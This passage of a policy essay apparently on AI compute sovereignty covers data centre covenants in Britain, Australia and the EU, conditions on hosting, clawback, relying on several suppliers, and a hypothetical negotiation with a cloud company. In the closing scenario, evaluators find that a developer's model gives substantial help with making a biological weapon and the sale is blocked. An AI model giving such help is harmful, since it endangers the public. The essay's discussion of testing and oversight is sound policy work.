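Britain published its own version, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), on 28 October. It sets tests on electricity bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. All data centres are "encouraged" to meet them, but strategic ones must do so to get help with planning and the grid. Strategic data centres must also agree a plan with local people for investment in things like parks and transport. Kat Jones, a Scottish campaigner, told Alexander (2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*) that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". That is fair for ordinary data centres, which lose nothing by ignoring it, but a strategic project could lose its place in the grid queue, which matters more to most builders than a fine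 would.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive goes further in that it is binding. Besides reporting their energy use, data centres above one megawatt must use their waste heat unless they can show that this isn't feasible.

None of the three includes a duty to make AI models safe. In *Great expectations*, the law firm Clayton Utz interprets the Australian document as covering the infrastructure rather than the models running on it. Britain comes closest by asking operators, as part of its security test, to work with the National Cyber Security Centre, share information with the government and take part in exercises on keeping essential services running. A data centre could still pass that test if its tenant trained an untested model.

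Australia may add requirements for AI models. *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, proposes separate conditions for AI training that would cover security and safety, among other topics. Some safety duties would suit such conditions because the data centre's operator can carry them out, while others depend on the AI developer.

| Duty | Who can carry it out | Where it belongs |
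|---|---|---|
| Protecting chips and stored models against theft | The operator for the building and network, the developer for access to the model | Partly in hosting conditions |
| Reporting break-ins and cyberattacks on the site | The operator | Hosting conditions |
| Keeping records of very large training runs | The operator, with information from the developer | Hosting conditions |
| Giving evaluators access | The developer for the model, the operator for computing time and a secure room | Both |
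| Reporting dangerous behaviour by a model | The developer | Law on selling models |
| Testing a model and withholding it if it fails | The developer | Law on selling models |

Firms can avoid hosting conditions by building elsewhere, so a long list of conditions might deter them even if each one is cheap to meet. Hosts that want to be strict about energy, jobs and security at once should therefore decide which requirement to give up first. Australia has already had to retreat on energy, though the resistance came from regional governments. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reports Albanese's concession to Queensland and the Northern Territory.

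In an interview in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia* (Walker, 2026), security researcher Janet Egan argues that a site used for training gives the host more leverage than one that only runs finished models. This is plausible while a training run is under way, because interrupting it is expensive and the new model is physically in the country. Before the run starts, a training site may give the host less leverage, because training doesn't have to be near customers and the developer can choose from more countries. A host that wants evaluators to have access during training should get a written commitment before the first run.

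### Pay for what the firm delivers

Announced investment is often much larger than what a firm has committed. In September 2025 the British government said that an AI Growth Zone in north-east England was set to attract up to £20 billion. EuropeanPowell reports that the science ministry, responding to a freedom of information request, described this figure as its estimate of the additional investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. No firm had committed the money, and ten large data centres in the region had planning permission before the zone existed.

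A government can protect itself by tying each concession to a milestone. The firm gets its grid capacity in stages and loses any it leaves unused. The government pays subsidies after construction, or pays them earlier but keeps the right to reclaim them (clawback).

Wisconsin's deal with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn shows that making incentives conditional can protect some public money, but not all of it. In 2017 Foxconn promised a $10 billion factory and 13,000 jobs in return for roughly $3 billion in state incentives. Most of the payments depended on hiring and investment, so when Foxconn fell far short, the state refused to pay. In 2021 the two sides agreed on a much smaller deal. But local governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and pipes, which no contract clause could recover. They were lucky that Microsoft later wanted land there for its Fairwater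 data centres.

The contract should also leave parliament free to change safety law. A government can promise an investor stable taxes and still state that a new safety rule, applied equally to everyone, is not a breach. The trade agreement between the EU and Canada similarly provides that a change in the law doesn't violate the investor protections merely because it reduces an investor's profits. Such a clause lowers the risk of a successful claim but doesn't prevent an investor from suing, and the legal fees alone may worry a small country.

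Firms will say that their lenders need certainty and that another country demands less. Lenders do have reason to worry, because a host government gains bargaining power once the data centre is built (the "obsolescing bargain") and could then change the terms. The government can answer with long notice periods and fixed tax terms. If the firm still insists on freezing AI safety law for twenty years, the government should let it go elsewhere, because nobody can estimate how much harm could follow from a promise to leave unknown dangers unregulated. Clawback may recover little if the local subsidiary owns few assets, so the government also needs a guarantee from the parent company.

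### Depend on more than one firm

A government is easier to threaten when one company supplies its cloud services, runs its largest data centre and provides the models that its hospitals use. *AI's Political Impact* notes that switching suppliers is costly enough to make the threat of a firm's withdrawal believable even if the firm never mentions it. The chapter recommends using several suppliers at each level, ensuring their systems work together, and keeping open-weight models available.

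The government can also own some compute. Britain's programme includes the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for researchers, and the UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises up to £2 billion over the coming years. Even if all of that went on computing capacity, it would buy roughly 100 of the 6,000 megawatts Britain wants, at the costs Kohli and colleagues give. Public compute on this scale can't replace the private companies, but it could let a safety institute test models on machines that no developer controls.

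*Sovereignty through managed dependence*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, argues that Australia has no credible path to self-sufficiency in AI. It recommends that Australia instead negotiate for access to whatever AI capabilities Americans have at home and for reliable American computing for sensitive work. Its argument is a serious objection to spending heavily on national models. *AI's Political Impact* adds that a commercial developer can move to another country if residents block its data centre, while a government that has tied its prestige to one has to absorb the loss.

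Neither argument rules out buying from several foreign firms. But diversifying is most useful against an ordinary commercial threat, because if all the firms are American, a single order from Washington can stop them all from supplying the host. A host that asks for every new American model as soon as it appears may also find it awkward to delay one for testing.

### A negotiation from first offer to expansion

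In a hypothetical example, a country of 30 million people can supply 400 megawatts to a new data centre from 2028. A foreign cloud company offers to build one for about $10 billion and rent it to an AI developer. The company wants a quick planning decision, a guaranteed grid connection and a fifteen-year freeze on AI regulation. It also wants the government to drop a bill that would require independent testing before a developer can sell a frontier model in the country.

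The government should start by estimating how much more the site is worth to the company than the next-best one. Suppose the next-best site is in a neighbouring country and would get power eighteen months later, and that this delay and a few smaller disadvantages make it worth $600 million less. The company will keep this figure to itself, but officials can estimate it from the neighbour's grid queue and the rent for similar buildings.

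The testing bill would cost the developer $30 million a year wherever the data centre is, so dropping it would not make the site more attractive. The government keeps the bill, publishes the full text and passes it before signing anything. It can still reduce the developer's cost, perhaps to $10 million, by accepting reports the developer has already prepared for the EU, as long as the government's own evaluators may check them and run further tests. The government can also negotiate over the reporting format, the protection of trade secrets and a few months' delay in the starting date. It should refuse to let the developer choose its evaluator, to raise the threshold to exempt the developer's models, or to give up the power to block a sale.

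To use the site, the company has to pay $300 million for storage and clean power and $100 million for security, which reduces the country's advantage to $200 million. The neighbour then offers $250 million in tax relief, which exceeds that advantage, so this time the company is telling the truth when it says it will go there.

| Change | The country's advantage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting position | $600 million |
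| Energy and security conditions | $200 million |
| The neighbour's tax relief | −$50 million |
| If the government drops the testing bill | still −$50 million |
| If it drops the security condition instead | $50 million |
| If it speeds up planning by six months instead | $100 million |

The government can win the project by speeding up planning, which is worth $150 million to the company, while keeping both safety measures intact. It has to hire more planners and give local people a fair hearing in less time. If it can't do that, it should relax the energy condition next, since it can measure the resulting expense and emissions. If the neighbouring country could supply power just as early, the government would start with almost no advantage, and even generous concessions might fail. It should then accept losing the data centre, because the testing bill would still protect people who use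 the developer's models.

In the contract, the government releases the grid capacity in four blocks of 100 megawatts. It also contributes $80 million to a substation, and the parent company guarantees repayment of a quarter of that money for each block left unbuilt. If the company stops at 300 megawatts, it repays $20 million and the last block goes to the next applicant. The concessions start only when construction starts, in case the company's home government taxes or forbids the project. The contract fixes tax terms for ten years, but the government can still change safety law during that time.

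Two years after the site opens, the country's evaluators find that the developer's newest model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, so the regulator blocks its sale. The developer hints that a planned 200-megawatt expansion is now in doubt. The cloud company has less reason to join the dispute, because it still collects rent and could lease the expansion to another tenant. The government should therefore talk to the cloud company separately and ask whether other tenants are interested before assuming that the expansion won't go ahead.

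The cloud company wants to expand because it can reuse the site's roads, cooling and staff. But it would have to buy new chips for the extension and could send those abroad instead, which limits what the government can demand. The government offers a second grid connection and the same planning service as before. In return, it asks for some computing time for its safety institute. It also opens half of the new capacity to competing operators so that the cloud company doesn't become its only supplier.

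The developer then offers to sign a long lease if the government lifts the ban and accepts a promise to monitor misuse. The government should refuse to trade approval for the lease, but offer to retest the model quickly once the developer has fixed it. It may lose the tenant, and it may also come under pressure from the developer's home government, which could threaten tariffs that would cost more than the whole data centre is worth. The bargaining positions above offer little protection against that pressure, beyond a rule that treats domestic and foreign developers alike and evaluators whose findings other governments can check.
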